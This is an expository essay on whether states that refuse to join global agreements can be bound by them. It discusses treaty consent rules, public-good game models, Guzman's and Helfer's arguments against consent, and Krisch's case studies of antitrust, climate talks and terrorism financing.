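# Fair-play and free-rider arguments for binding states that refuse to join global agreements

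## Consent, holdouts and global public goods

Fair-play and free-rider arguments seek to justify holding a state to a global agreement it has refused to join. They concern benefits, such as a stable climate or protection from a worldwide catastrophe, that every state enjoys even if it did nothing to produce them. A state can therefore benefit from an agreement without joining it, and in some cases one state outside can ruin the result for everyone. A holdout is a state that stays outside an agreement others want it to support, whatever its reason. Other states have little power over a holdout under international law, because treaties bind only the states that agree to them. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have questioned whether consent should be required, often with environmental treaties in mind, and the same question arises for proposed limits on the development of dangerous AI systems.

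### The consent requirement

The consent requirement is the rule that an international obligation binds a state only if the state has accepted it. States wrote this rule into the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make and apply treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligation or right for a third state, meaning one that is not a party to it, "without its consent". Under Article 35, a third state acquires an obligation only if the parties intend to create one and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Article 36 requires less for rights. It presumes that a third state assents to a right offered to it unless there is some sign to the contrary.

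Article 36 also requires a state that exercises such a right to respect the conditions attached to it. This could provide a legal basis for binding some holdouts, but probably very few. A state whose air is cleaner because its neighbours cut their pollution, for example, is not exercising any right that their treaty gave it.

Consent also governs what happens before and after a state joins a treaty. Two-thirds of the states at a conference can adopt a treaty's text, but this does not bind any of them to it. A state that has signed subject to ratification (the later step that binds it to the treaty) must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but it can end that duty by making clear that it will not become a party. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it.

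Customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do, applies more widely. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set out how to identify it in *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). A customary rule requires a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law. Both are necessary, because practice without acceptance is only a habit and conviction without practice is "mere aspiration". When both are present, the rule binds all states, including those that never took a position on it, because the Commission understood acceptance as a shared legal conviction rather than each state's formal consent. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule will come to bind non-parties as custom.

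A state can be exempt from a customary rule only as a persistent objector, and only for as long as its objection lasts. A persistent objector is a state that opposed the rule while it was still forming and has kept up its opposition since. The state must object clearly, make the objection known to other states, and repeat it whenever silence would suggest that it had given way. It must also show that it qualifies. The United Nations commentaries give the example of states that opposed a territorial sea of twelve miles when the usual claims were three, four or six. An objection made after the rule has formed is too late, since there is "no such thing as a subsequent objector rule". The Commission left open whether persistent objection can work against peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which international law allows no departure.

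One weakness of custom as a way of binding holdouts without their agreement is that no rule forms for any state if a significant number object, because there is then no general practice. The International Court of Justice faced a version of this problem in 1996, when it considered whether custom specifically prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. It found that a legal conviction against their use was beginning to form, but that continued adherence to nuclear deterrence prevented a rule from emerging.

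Custom is also too imprecise. The economist Scott Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), pointed out that customary law calls for the "equitable utilization" of shared resources but doesn't define an equitable division, so states have to negotiate one. The international lawyer Nico Krisch, in *The Decay of Consent* (2014), noted that legal scholars also tend to regard custom as too slow and unpredictable for regulation. An agreement on who will cut what, by how much and by when will almost always be a treaty, which again requires each state's consent.

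The consent requirement has always had critics. According to Krisch, critics in the 1990s argued mainly on moral grounds, citing human rights or an international community with values of its own. Since about 2000, they have more often argued that the requirement prevents states from solving shared problems, as the legal scholars Andrew Guzman and Laurence Helfer have in particular. This newer criticism depends on the idea of a global public good.

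### Public goods and how states produce them

Economists call a good public if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can keep others from using it. *Why Cooperate?*, the political scientist Kerry Whiteside's (2009) review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives the standard example of a lighthouse, whose beam serves every passing ship whether or not the ship's owner helped to pay for the lamp. With a global public good, no state can be shut out of the benefit, and one state's enjoyment of it does not reduce another's.

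Unlike a public good, a club good is one that its members can keep from outsiders. A satellite navigation signal is a public good if the operator broadcasts it openly and a club good if the operator encrypts it and sells the key. Whether a benefit is public can therefore depend on whether its providers can exclude outsiders and choose to do so. Holdouts are much less of a problem for clubs, since a state that will not pay goes without the benefit.

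The harm a holdout does depends on how contributions combine. The supply of an aggregate-effort good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Limiting climate change is the usual example. Each tonne of greenhouse gas a state avoids emitting helps a little, wherever the state is, and the absence of a very small country hardly matters.

For a weakest-link good, the amount supplied depends on whoever contributes least. In the classic illustration, which *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* credits to a 1983 article by Hirshleifer, the inhabitants of an island each build a stretch of dyke against the sea. The water comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Eradicating a disease has the same structure, because a single country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the others.

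A single-best-effort good needs only one capable supplier, or a small group. A reviewer of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* gave the example of an asteroid-deflection system. If one state builds it, everyone is safe, and the builder may well gain more than it spends. The reviewer still expected too little supply without coordination, because leaders who could pay for the system would prefer that another capable country pay instead.

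### Ten states

An example shows why these differences matter for binding holdouts. Suppose ten equal states are considering an agreement to hold back from some activity. Each state that holds back loses 5 units and provides a benefit of 1 unit to each of the ten, itself included. If all ten join, each gains 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. If one stays out, it gains 9 from the others' restraint and loses nothing, while each of the nine members gains 9 and loses 5, for a net gain of 4.

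Each state does better by staying out, whatever the others do, because it loses 5 through its own restraint and gains only 1 from it. Yet if all ten stay out, each ends with 0, when each could have had 5 if all had joined. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which every player does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Barrett argued that problems such as ozone depletion and climate change have roughly this form. Within a country, a court could enforce a bargain, but no third party can effectively enforce one between states, so a treaty has to give its members reasons of their own to join and to stay.

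A threat by the members to abandon the whole agreement if anyone left may not supply such a reason, because an outsider may not believe it. Nine remaining members would net 4 each by carrying on and 0 by giving up, so carrying out the threat would hurt them more than the departure did. The group can keep shrinking in this way until six members remain, each netting 1. If one of those six left, the other five would gain nothing by continuing. Barrett found the same difficulty in more general models. When three or more states can renegotiate their agreement, they may be unable to design one that sustains full cooperation. The difficulty is often worst where cooperation would bring the largest gains, because keeping states in then takes heavier penalties, which also hurt the states that impose them.

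In a weakest-link version of the example, restraint still lowers a state's payoff by 5, but each state receives 10 only if all ten hold back, and otherwise receives nothing. If all ten hold back, each again nets 5. If one refuses and races ahead while the others hold back, it gains 7 from its lead and the other nine each lose 5.

| Outcome | The refuser | Each of the other nine | All ten together |
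|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-effort good, all restrain | no refuser | 5 (all ten) | 50 |
| Aggregate-effort good, one stays out | 9 | 4 | 45 |
| Weakest-link good, all restrain | no refuser | 5 (all ten) | 50 |
| Weakest-link good, one refuses | 7 | −5 | −38 |

The state outside the aggregate-effort agreement is a free rider because it enjoys a good that others provide without contributing its share. The state that races ahead is a spoiler because its refusal destroys the good, or greatly reduces it, for everyone. In this example, the spoiler's payoff of 7 comes entirely from its own lead, and none of it from the safety that the other nine were trying to achieve. The members therefore can't accuse it of living off their sacrifices, as they can the free rider, but they can complain that it made those sacrifices useless.

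The spoiler also gains less by refusing than the free rider gains by staying out, 2 compared with 4. But the others lose 90 when the spoiler refuses, and a total of only 9 when the free rider stays out. Because the spoiler gains so little, a fairly small inducement or penalty could persuade it to join, provided that it comes in time.

The value of racing ahead also determines what sort of problem the ten states have. If a lead were worth 3 instead of 7, no state would want to refuse if it expected the others to restrain themselves, since 5 is more than 3. A state would refuse only if it feared that another state was about to. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Reliable information about the others might then be enough to hold the agreement together, without binding any state against its will.

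In practice, a holdout can be both a free rider and a spoiler. When some countries cut their production of a harmful substance, factories elsewhere may produce more of it, an effect economists call leakage. A holdout that gains this production benefits from the others' cuts and cancels part of them. A holdout's size also matters. If one state accounted for half of the world's emissions, its absence would badly damage even an aggregate-effort good.

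Free riding can continue even when every state has joined a treaty. Barrett observed that negotiators can bring every state in by asking so little that none gains by leaving, but then all of them supply too little of the good. He also distinguished a participation deficit, in which states needed to solve a problem do not join the treaty, from a compliance deficit, in which states bound by a rule do not follow it. The two are connected because a party that dislikes its obligations can usually give notice and leave, so a treaty that cannot discourage states from staying out will also have trouble disciplining its members.

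### Other reasons for staying out

The terms "free rider" and "spoiler" describe how a state's refusal affects a global public good, but not why the state refused. Two reasons for refusing deserve separate treatment because they change what other states can fairly ask of it.

Some holdouts would join an agreement on better terms. In the aggregate-effort example, joining leaves the last state worse off by a net 4 and the other nine better off by a total of 9. Any payment between those figures would leave everyone better off than if the state stayed out. A state that refuses to join for less than 8 may be entirely willing to restrain itself, but is bargaining over how to divide the gains. Its demand may be greedy, or it may be reasonable, for instance if the state is poor or if others did most to cause the problem.

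A state that can spoil the good has much more bargaining power. If the other nine learn of its refusal early enough to drop their own restraint, they each end with 0 instead of 5. They would therefore give up as much as 45 in total to bring it in, although 2 would make up for what it loses by joining. All ten states have this power, and if several use it, their combined demands can easily exceed what the agreement is worth.

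Payments also need funding. In Barrett's account of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, compensating developing countries mainly shifted the cooperation problem to industrialized countries. They now had to be induced to keep paying as well as to keep cutting their own emissions.

Other holdouts sincerely think the scheme is worthless. Suppose that one of the ten states gets no benefit from anyone's restraint. Joining would cost it 5 and return nothing. The other nine would gain 9 from its restraint, so the group would be richer by 4, but at the expense of a state that had no reason to want the good. Barrett held that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and that forcing a country with no interest in a good to help supply it would not necessarily be fair. That seems right when the country merely fails to contribute. It is less obviously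 right when the country's conduct destroys something the others need, since even a sincerely indifferent state can do great damage.

A sincere state can also be wrong. It may be receiving the full 9 while its government believes the danger is imaginary, and evidence might change its mind where money would not. But these cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a free rider has every reason to say it sees no value in the scheme, and a bargainer has every reason to understate what the good is worth to it.

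### Three senses of "bound"

To say that a holdout should be bound can mean that it is legally obliged, so that breaking the rule would breach international law. It can also mean that the state is morally obliged and does wrong if it refuses to contribute its share. Or it can mean that others may justifiably pressure the state to change its conduct, for example by restricting trade with it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on authority draws a related distinction among three claims about a government: that it is justified in enforcing its directives by coercion, that it can impose duties on citizens by issuing them, and that it has a right to rule. The first could be true without the others. Likewise, states could be justified in coercing another state without having the power to impose duties on it or a right to rule it. Whether that state has a legal obligation is a further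 question.

A state that ratified a pointless treaty is legally obliged to perform it, whatever the moral case for doing so. Under the principle of fair play, those who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens. A state that benefits from its neighbours' restraint may therefore owe them something, even though Article 34 leaves it free of any duty under their treaty. Pressure can also be justified against someone who has done nothing wrong. Health officers, for example, may isolate a traveller who unknowingly carries a dangerous infection. And there are some duties that outsiders may not enforce. A rich state may owe help to a poor one, although no third state is entitled to extract the money by force.

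An argument for one of these conclusions does not by itself establish the others. If the world would be better off if treaties could bind outsiders, that is a reason to change the law, but it does not show that today's holdouts are violating it. Showing that a free rider acts unfairly does not settle who may respond or how. And even if states may defend themselves against a spoiler, that does not oblige the spoiler to obey all their rules, including those unrelated to the danger.

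## The welfare argument against requiring every state's consent

Guzman (2012) argued in *Against Consent* that the consent requirement does more harm than good. A state will not consent to a treaty that would leave it worse off, so a treaty can bind only states that expect to lose nothing by it. Many worthwhile changes would help most states a great deal but leave a few worse off. The requirement blocks these changes along with harmful ones, which strongly favors existing arrangements over better ones.

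Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. Guzman objects that the consent requirement allows Pareto improvements but blocks many Kaldor-Hicks improvements.

His main example is a polluter and its victim. Suppose smoke from one state's factories drifts over its neighbour, and pollution controls would leave the polluter 6 units worse off and the neighbour 10 units better off. The two states together would gain 4, so the controls are a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. But the polluter has no reason to sign a treaty that makes it worse off, so the smoke continues unless customary law already forbids it.

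States agree easily when they all gain. The 1874 treaty that founded what is now the Universal Postal Union originally required each country to deliver foreign mail without payment. Delivering it cost each postal service money, but being able to write to people abroad was worth far more, and almost every country is now a member.

Requiring consent is not quite the same as requiring Pareto improvements. Willing states can often go ahead without a state that would lose by joining. By 2012, 156 states had joined the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines, although the United States and others had stayed out. The requirement also doesn't protect states from agreements among others. The members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, have all consented to its practices, but most of the countries that pay higher prices as a result have not. The consent requirement is a serious obstacle mainly when an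 agreement can't work well without a state that would lose by joining.

The consent requirement can also defeat agreements that would benefit everyone. In the earlier example of ten states and an aggregate-effort good, restraint by all ten is a Pareto improvement, but it fails because each state does better by staying out. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled climate agreements and found that, without penalties on non-participants, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. He blamed what he called the "Westphalian dilemma", after the 1648 peace commonly associated with state sovereignty. Agreements between states are essentially voluntary, so no government can stop the free riding. His remedy, a small trade penalty on non-participants, would keep the consent requirement but make refusal expensive.

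### Can the winners pay the losers?

An obvious reply to Guzman is that the victim could pay the polluter. With a payment of 8, each state ends up 2 better off, so both should consent. The right payments can turn any Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement.

This reply draws on the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal right. Suppose the polluter needed its neighbour's permission to emit smoke. Permission would save the polluter 6 and cost the neighbour 10, so the neighbour would not sell it and the polluter would install the controls. The air ends up clean under either rule, but the rule determines who pays. As Guzman noted, a state that is legally free to pollute has the stronger position in negotiations.

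If bargaining were free, the consent requirement would affect how states divided the gains without reducing the total. Guzman's argument therefore depends on bargaining being expensive. What parties spend or lose in reaching a deal is what economists call transaction costs, and it includes the effort of finding out what each side wants and the damage that continues while they negotiate. In the example, the controls are worth only 4 more than they cost, so the two states will not make a deal if reaching it would use up more than 4.

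Getting every state's consent becomes harder as the number of parties grows. Guzman pointed out that 23 states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement, while its successor, the World Trade Organization, had 153 members by the time he wrote. He judged that its latest round of talks, which began in 2001, had almost certainly failed. The number of members is probably not the whole explanation, because states may have settled the easier issues in the eight earlier rounds, leaving harder ones such as agriculture. Those earlier rounds also needed the participants' consent, yet they helped cut average tariffs in industrialized countries from about 40% to under 4%. This shows that a system based on consent can achieve a great deal when states have concessions to trade.

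It is also hard to tell which failed negotiations support Guzman's argument, because an outside observer can see that there was no deal but not why. Guzman described the refusal of some states to join the landmine ban as a failure to offer them enough. But perhaps those states valued keeping their mines more than the other states valued their joining, so no offer worth making would have been enough. In that case, their joining would not have been a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, and the consent requirement did not block anything the welfare argument supports.

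Payments can also encourage the reluctance they are meant to overcome. Suppose a second state upwind would have to spend 6 on controls but would gain 8 from cleaner air at home. It would install them without any treaty. Once it sees the first polluter receive 8, however, it has a reason to delay and to understate its gain. The victim can't easily check this, so it might pay 8 for controls it would have got for nothing, or it might refuse and endure the smoke for longer. Every government that expects to be in a similar position later has the same reason to look reluctant. Guzman counted this strategic holding out among the drawbacks of requiring consent, and he hoped that weakening the requirement would make it harder for states to demand payment for accepting beneficial policies.

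Negotiators could avoid payments by making the agreement void unless every state joins. In the ten-state example, no state could then stay out and collect 9, so each would choose between 5 and 0. But Guzman thought this "doomsday" approach too fragile. He noted that 189 states had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were outside it. Some of those four may have preferred no treaty to joining one. If so, they would have refused to join despite the clause, and the world would have lost a treaty that Guzman considered very successful. He found that states have sometimes won agreement by removing the status quo as an option, as in disputes over fisheries and intellectual property, but only when they had the power to do so.

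### Three defences of consent

Guzman considered three reasons for keeping the requirement despite these drawbacks. One is that states may ignore rules they never accepted, since international law has few ways to force them to comply. He replied that high compliance has little value in itself. Everyone would comply with a rule requiring people to breathe in oxygen, but the rule would accomplish nothing. Almost every significant war involves war crimes, but the prohibition is worth having if it prevents some of them. States also often break rules they have accepted, so consent does not guarantee compliance.

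This reply works well for war crimes, because each crime prevented is a benefit whatever happens elsewhere. It also works for aggregate-effort goods, but it is much weaker for weakest-link goods. In the earlier weakest-link example, when nine of ten states showed restraint, each of the nine ended up 5 units worse off than if none had tried, so a rule with 90% compliance would have been worse than no rule.

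The second defence is that a rule made without the consent of those it binds may be illegitimate. Guzman focused on one purpose of legitimacy, which is to filter out bad rules by giving opponents a proper chance to object, and argued that this does not require unanimity. Most people would call it undemocratic to require every member of a national parliament to agree before a law could pass, because that would give small groups too much power.

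The comparison with a parliament is only partly convincing. Citizens who lose a vote have usually had an equal say in choosing the parliament, and they may win the next election. In a vote among states, a country of a million people counts as much as one of a billion, so a majority of states can represent a minority of the world's population. Consent may also matter because it lets a people govern itself, whether or not it filters out bad rules.

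The third defence is the closest to Guzman's own concerns. Every state's acceptance of a rule is about as good evidence as anyone could have that the rule does more good than harm. Guzman agreed, but thought that requiring every state's consent blocks too many good rules. He saw no reason to believe that the present system strikes the right balance between the risk of allowing harmful rules and the risk of blocking good ones.

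He may be right about the balance, but showing it would require a comparison with another way of making decisions. Dropping the consent requirement would not give states a rule that admits all Kaldor-Hicks improvements and nothing else. Suppose a proposal would give two states 2 units each and take 10 from a third. Majority rule would pass it, leaving the three states 6 units worse off in total, whereas a unanimity rule would rightly block it. Votes show how many states favour a proposal, but not how much each would gain or lose. Nor can officials simply add up the gains and losses, because governments have reasons to misreport them. If officials measure losses by what each state would pay to avoid them, a poor country's losses will look small merely because it has little money.

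Guzman's case is stronger over a long series of decisions. If the two neighbours were each the polluter in five disputes and the victim in five others, requiring controls in all ten would cost each state 30 and bring it 50. Both could then sensibly accept a procedure that sometimes overruled them, although a state that is always upwind would have no such reason to agree. The prospect of gaining over many decisions may partly explain why the European Union has been able to move away from unanimity, a change that Guzman cited with approval.

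### Guzman's modest proposal

Guzman's recommendation is mild compared with his broad attack on consent. He had some sympathy for a world legislature but thought it unrealistic, partly because states would have to consent to creating one. Handing decisions to a new international organization would also require their consent. A state that would rather free ride on a fishing agreement would also rather stay outside an organization that could set its fishing quota.

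Guzman therefore placed his hopes in existing international organizations and, to a lesser extent, in international tribunals. Both produce soft law, norms that have some legal character but do not formally bind states. An organization can usually issue resolutions, guidelines or codes of conduct without every member's agreement. A tribunal's ruling normally binds only the parties to the dispute, but it affects what other states regard as lawful. Guzman wanted organizations to speak more forcefully, and states and commentators to put more pressure on governments that ignored them.

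In the polluter example, if ignoring an organization's recommendation would do 1 unit of damage to the polluter's reputation, the polluter should accept controls for a payment of 5 instead of 6. If the damage would exceed 6, it should install the controls without being paid. Soft law therefore reduces the payment needed for agreement, and can replace it altogether where the burden is small. Guzman expected that a few states would find it harder to resist policies that "impose small costs" on their people. But he justified his proposal with nuclear weapons and climate change, where some states would bear very large burdens, and it would probably do least about those problems.

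He admitted that critics could call it both too weak and too strong. Stronger organizations might pursue goals that their members do not share, and the members would normally need unanimous consent to overrule the organizations' mistakes. He accepted these risks because he thought international law currently "has too much consent".

### Binding members who object

Some rules already bind states that did not accept them, so researchers can study whether states obey such rules. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer 2007) defines nonconsensual lawmaking as creating a legal obligation that binds a member of a treaty or international organization even though that member has not ratified or otherwise accepted it. For example, a majority of a treaty's members might amend it for all of them, or a tribunal might interpret it more broadly than a member intended.

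This definition covers only members, and Helfer expressly left out the effects of treaties on states that are not parties to them. The line is not always clear, because a state can be outside a treaty but belong to an organization that deals with the same subject. In Resolution 1373 of 2001, for example, the UN Security Council ordered all UN members to act against the financing of terrorism. This bound many states that had not ratified the treaty on that subject, but it bound them as members of the United Nations.

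Helfer answered the objection that these rules are consensual because each member accepted the procedure for making them when it joined. He argued that most treaties do not signal so openly that their obligations will grow, and that states, unlike citizens, often remain able to disobey. A new obligation can greatly increase the control over its own affairs that a state gives up as a member, even if the state approved the procedure that produced it.

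The point about disobedience does not really answer the objection. Two companies that agree to arbitration have consented to abide by the result, even if the loser is later tempted not to pay. The point about what members could foresee is better, but its force varies. A state that accepts majority votes on how quickly to phase out certain chemicals has a fair idea of what it may have to do, but a state may not have foreseen a duty that a tribunal later finds in an old treaty. It also matters whether members can leave. Helfer noted that withdrawal is often very difficult in practice, and that it does not excuse a state's earlier violations.

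Advance consent is a matter of degree. A member that knew roughly what to expect and could have left has little ground for complaint when it loses a vote. A state that never joined has not given even this weaker kind of consent, so the precedents Helfer collected offer limited support for binding it.

### When would unwilling states comply?

Helfer was more worried than Guzman about disobedience. Binding unwilling members reduces the participation deficit, because the rule covers states that would not have accepted it, but it may increase the compliance deficit. A member that dislikes a new rule could try to renegotiate it, look for an escape clause or withdraw. These options are usually slow, narrow or burdensome, so Helfer expected that a state determined to avoid the rule would most often break it. He cited Barrett's account of former Soviet states that couldn't meet their obligations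 under the Montreal Protocol in the early 1990s. Withdrawing would have made them worse off and the other parties would not renegotiate, so non-compliance looked attractive.

The possibility of being outvoted later also discourages states from joining. To attract them, negotiators may have to weaken the standards or monitoring, or offer other benefits. Some of the participation deficit can therefore return before the agreement has any members to bind.

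Helfer argued that this trade-off disappears in some situations because compliance is each state's best choice. His most favourable example was the financing of terrorism, which he analysed as a Stag Hunt. In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose that every state gains 4 if all of them freeze terrorists' funds. If even one state does not, the terrorists bank there, and each state that froze funds loses 1. A state that does nothing gets 0. This is a coordination game, also called an assurance game because each state needs assurance that the others will act too. Helfer argued that a rule binding every state at once can provide that assurance.

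But he went too far in calling compliance a "dominant strategy". That term means a choice that is best whatever the others do, and freezing funds is best only if the others freeze them too. The game is also stable when no state freezes funds. A binding rule helps only if states believe that others will obey it.

Helfer's evidence is suggestive at best. By early 2005, states had reportedly frozen $147 million belonging to 435 individuals and groups linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, although he noted that the figure might be inflated. The United States was also pressing governments to comply, and an international body was blacklisting countries with lax financial controls, so it is hard to know how much of the result came from assurance and how much from pressure. Helfer also acknowledged that terrorist attacks had continued, which led him to consider less favourable games.

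One of these was the weakest-link game, with airport security as the example. If hijackers look for the least secure airport, each country will only match the lowest standard. In a milder version, the weaker-link game, better screening at a busy airport does some good even if others lag behind. A binding rule is not enough in either case, because some countries can't afford the equipment, and others face little threat and would rather let richer countries pay. Helfer thought monitoring could help tell these countries apart, so that the first group received assistance and the second faced pressure.

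The weakest-link structure does not by itself make compliance attractive. In the earlier example of a weakest-link good, a binding rule would leave the spoiler just as tempted to race ahead. Helfer's argument would apply only if the spoiler valued shared restraint more than a lead.

Environmental protection is a harder case because, according to Helfer, it is usually a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose that nine of the ten states in the aggregate-effort example restrain themselves and that a new rule binds the tenth. The tenth state gets 5 if it obeys and 9 if it does not, so it will disobey unless it expects a penalty worth more than 4. If it disobeys, the other nine get 4 each, as they did when it was outside the agreement, so the rule has replaced a participation deficit with a compliance deficit of the same size.

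Helfer did see a role for binding revisions to environmental treaties. If new research shows that all members would gain from stricter limits, a majority vote can bring those limits in sooner, though the members would probably have agreed to them eventually. If the research shows that some would gain and others lose, a majority can impose the limits on the losers, who then have good reason to break them. The power to bind is most useful when disobedience is most likely. Helfer thought that treaties could reduce this problem by reserving benefits for members that comply, and that regular meetings might gradually change what governments want.

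Human rights treaties were Helfer's least promising case. A state can protect its own people's rights whatever other states do, so there is usually no collective problem for a binding rule to solve. Helfer reviewed several explanations of why states ratify these treaties: powerful countries press them to, new democracies want to constrain future governments, or ratification looks good. Under each explanation, governments are likely to resist at least some rulings that go beyond what they accepted. In the late 1990s, three Caribbean states withdrew from human rights treaties and tribunals whose decisions had in effect ended the death penalty in the region.

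Human rights also pose a problem for both arguments, because Guzman and Helfer mostly treated a state as a single actor that pursues its citizens' welfare. When a tribunal orders a government to stop abusing prisoners, the government may count the order as a loss while people under its control gain from it. Whether binding that state increases welfare then depends on whose welfare one counts.

### Inefficiency and wrongdoing

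Suppose these difficulties could be overcome and a rule would reliably make a reluctant state worse off by 6 and another state better off by 10. The reluctant state might be a polluter whose smoke harms the other state, or a free rider on the other state's efforts. Or it might have done nothing to the other state and taken nothing from it, but own a mountain where the other state would like to build a flood-warning station. The net gain is 4 in all three cases, so the welfare argument supports binding the reluctant state equally in each.

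The second state can complain that the polluter is damaging its air, or that the free rider is taking advantage of its work. Its only complaint against the owner of the mountain is that it would gain more from the station than the owner would lose. That may be a good reason for the owner to agree, or for other states to offer the owner money, but it does not show that the owner wrongs anyone by refusing.

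If every state must always do whatever produces the most good overall, then all three act wrongly, but so does any rich state that spends money at home when it could do more good abroad. Guzman was arguing about how states should make law, and he did not claim that a state wrongs the others whenever it rejects an efficient rule. A holdout could accept everything he said about efficiency and still ask why it should be the one to bear the burden.

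## How far consent has weakened in practice

Guzman argued that states should rely less on consent, Helfer thought they had already begun to, and Krisch investigated whether they had. Binding a holdout would be less radical if states already make rules for one another without consent, because a new agreement could build on that practice. Otherwise, its supporters would first have to change how states behave.

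His 2014 study covered antitrust (the law against cartels and monopolies), climate change and the financing of terrorism. For each, he asked whether states had moved away from treaties that bind only the states that agree to them and, if so, what they had moved to.

### Looking where change was most likely

Krisch chose three subjects on which the consent requirement should have been under particular pressure. All involve global public goods, and together they cover the main ways of producing such goods. Limiting climate change is an aggregate-effort good, stopping terrorist financing is closer to a weakest-link good, and breaking up a worldwide cartel can be a single-best-effort good, since one large jurisdiction may be able to do it for buyers everywhere.

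Social scientists call such subjects most-likely cases, meaning those where the change is most expected. If states still insisted on consent where they had most to gain from dropping it, they would probably insist on it elsewhere too. Finding that consent had weakened would be much weaker evidence about other subjects, because these three were chosen for the pressure to drop it. Three cases also could not show that the need for public goods had caused the change, because powerful states might have acted without others' consent for reasons of their own.

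Krisch looked for four forms of nonconsensual action: collective, multilateral, unilateral and informal. States acting collectively might treat a norm as binding on all states, including those that reject it. A multilateral institution might have the power to decide without every member's agreement, for example by majority vote. A single powerful state might apply its own law to conduct abroad. Officials might agree informally on standards that create no legal duties but put outsiders at a disadvantage if they ignore them.

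Unilateral and informal action can leave the consent requirement formally intact. A state that gives in to such pressure usually takes on no new obligation under international law, although it may have little real choice.

### Antitrust

Companies in several countries can fix the price of a product they sell worldwide, and no international body has the power to stop them. National authorities have instead applied their own law abroad. In 1945, in a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, a US appeals court held that American law covered agreements made abroad by foreign companies if the agreements were meant to affect US imports and did so. In 1988, the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's power to act against wood pulp producers outside its borders that had fixed prices for buyers inside them. Krisch noted that the European court remained more cautious than American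 courts about basing jurisdiction on effects alone.

This power depends on the size of the market. A company that makes a third of its sales in the European Union will pay a large fine rather than leave. If a country that accounts for one percent of its sales passes the same law, the company may stop selling there. In 2001, the European Commission did what few other authorities could have done and blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that US regulators had cleared.

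Attempts to write worldwide antitrust rules failed. Members of the World Trade Organization dropped the subject from their negotiations in 2004, and national authorities have cooperated mostly through an informal network that issues recommendations. One explanation is that governments expected too little benefit from a treaty, but Krisch observed that this leaves out how unilateral enforcement affects their expectations. The United States and the European Union can already protect their own consumers this way, so a treaty would offer them less than it would offer a small country.

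Small countries can't count on powerful states' antitrust laws to protect them. After several companies fixed vitamin prices worldwide, the US Supreme Court held in 2004 that foreign buyers could not sue under American antitrust law for harm independent of the cartel's effects in the United States. A powerful state may therefore provide a good for everyone only roughly as far as doing so serves its own interest.

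Antitrust is good evidence that large states can regulate without others' consent, but weaker evidence that consent has weakened over time. There was never an effective antitrust treaty to bypass, and the Alcoa decision was almost seventy years old when Krisch wrote. Unilateral enforcement also binds only companies. When another state blocks a merger that a government would have allowed, that government's permission loses most of its effect, but the government has no new legal duty.

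### Climate conferences

The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, so their annual conferences take decisions by consensus. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of states blocked the adoption of an accord that a much larger group supported. A year later, in Cancún, only Bolivia objected to the final package. The Mexican president of the conference declared it adopted anyway, arguing that consensus did not give one country a veto. In Doha in 2012, the conference president declared another package adopted despite Russia's objections, which Belarus and Ukraine supported.

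These rulings weakened the practice of consensus, but they did not impose emission cuts on an unwilling state. The Cancún decisions recorded voluntary pledges and set up a fund for developing countries. The Doha package included new targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited industrialized countries' emissions. Those targets could bind only states that accepted them, and Russia had declined to take one.

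The presidents overrode the objectors' power to stop everyone else. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, traced that power to the standing conference of all members that many treaties now have. The conference must approve a new text before any member can accept it, whereas if states simply make a contract, those who are willing can go ahead without the rest. A state can therefore use its place in the conference to block or weaken obligations that it never intends to take on. Meyer thought this had happened in 2010, when members of the International Criminal Court adopted amendments on the crime of aggression. They needed consensus in practice, so states that favoured weaker amendments won concessions, although some of them were unlikely to ratify the result.

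A majority vote can therefore either let willing states cooperate despite a holdout or bind the holdout to cooperate with them. Cancún and Doha are examples only of the first. Even that led Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to hold up the work of one of the climate convention's main negotiating bodies for an entire session in June 2013, demanding a discussion of how the conferences make decisions.

The European Union acted unilaterally on climate when it decided to include international flights in its emissions trading system, under which polluters must hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Ginsburg (2014) cited this decision in *From Contract to Status*, one of several published comments on Krisch's article. He doubted that such action would do much to raise standards in other countries, because trade rules restrict how much of its environmental regulation a state can impose on others.

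He also thought Krisch had understated the difficulty of the problem, because leakage to countries with weaker rules makes the climate partly a weakest-link good. But this is true only to the extent that emissions actually move. If two countries cut a total of 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20, global emissions still fall by 80 tonnes, whereas in a pure weakest-link case they would not fall at all.

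### Terrorism financing

The Security Council went much further against terrorism. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, UN members had negotiated a series of treaties on terrorism, but only two states had joined all twelve that were then open. Less than three weeks after the attacks, the Council passed Resolution 1373, which ordered states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. As Helfer described it, the resolution imposed on all 191 UN members the core of a treaty that four states had ratified and that was not yet in force.

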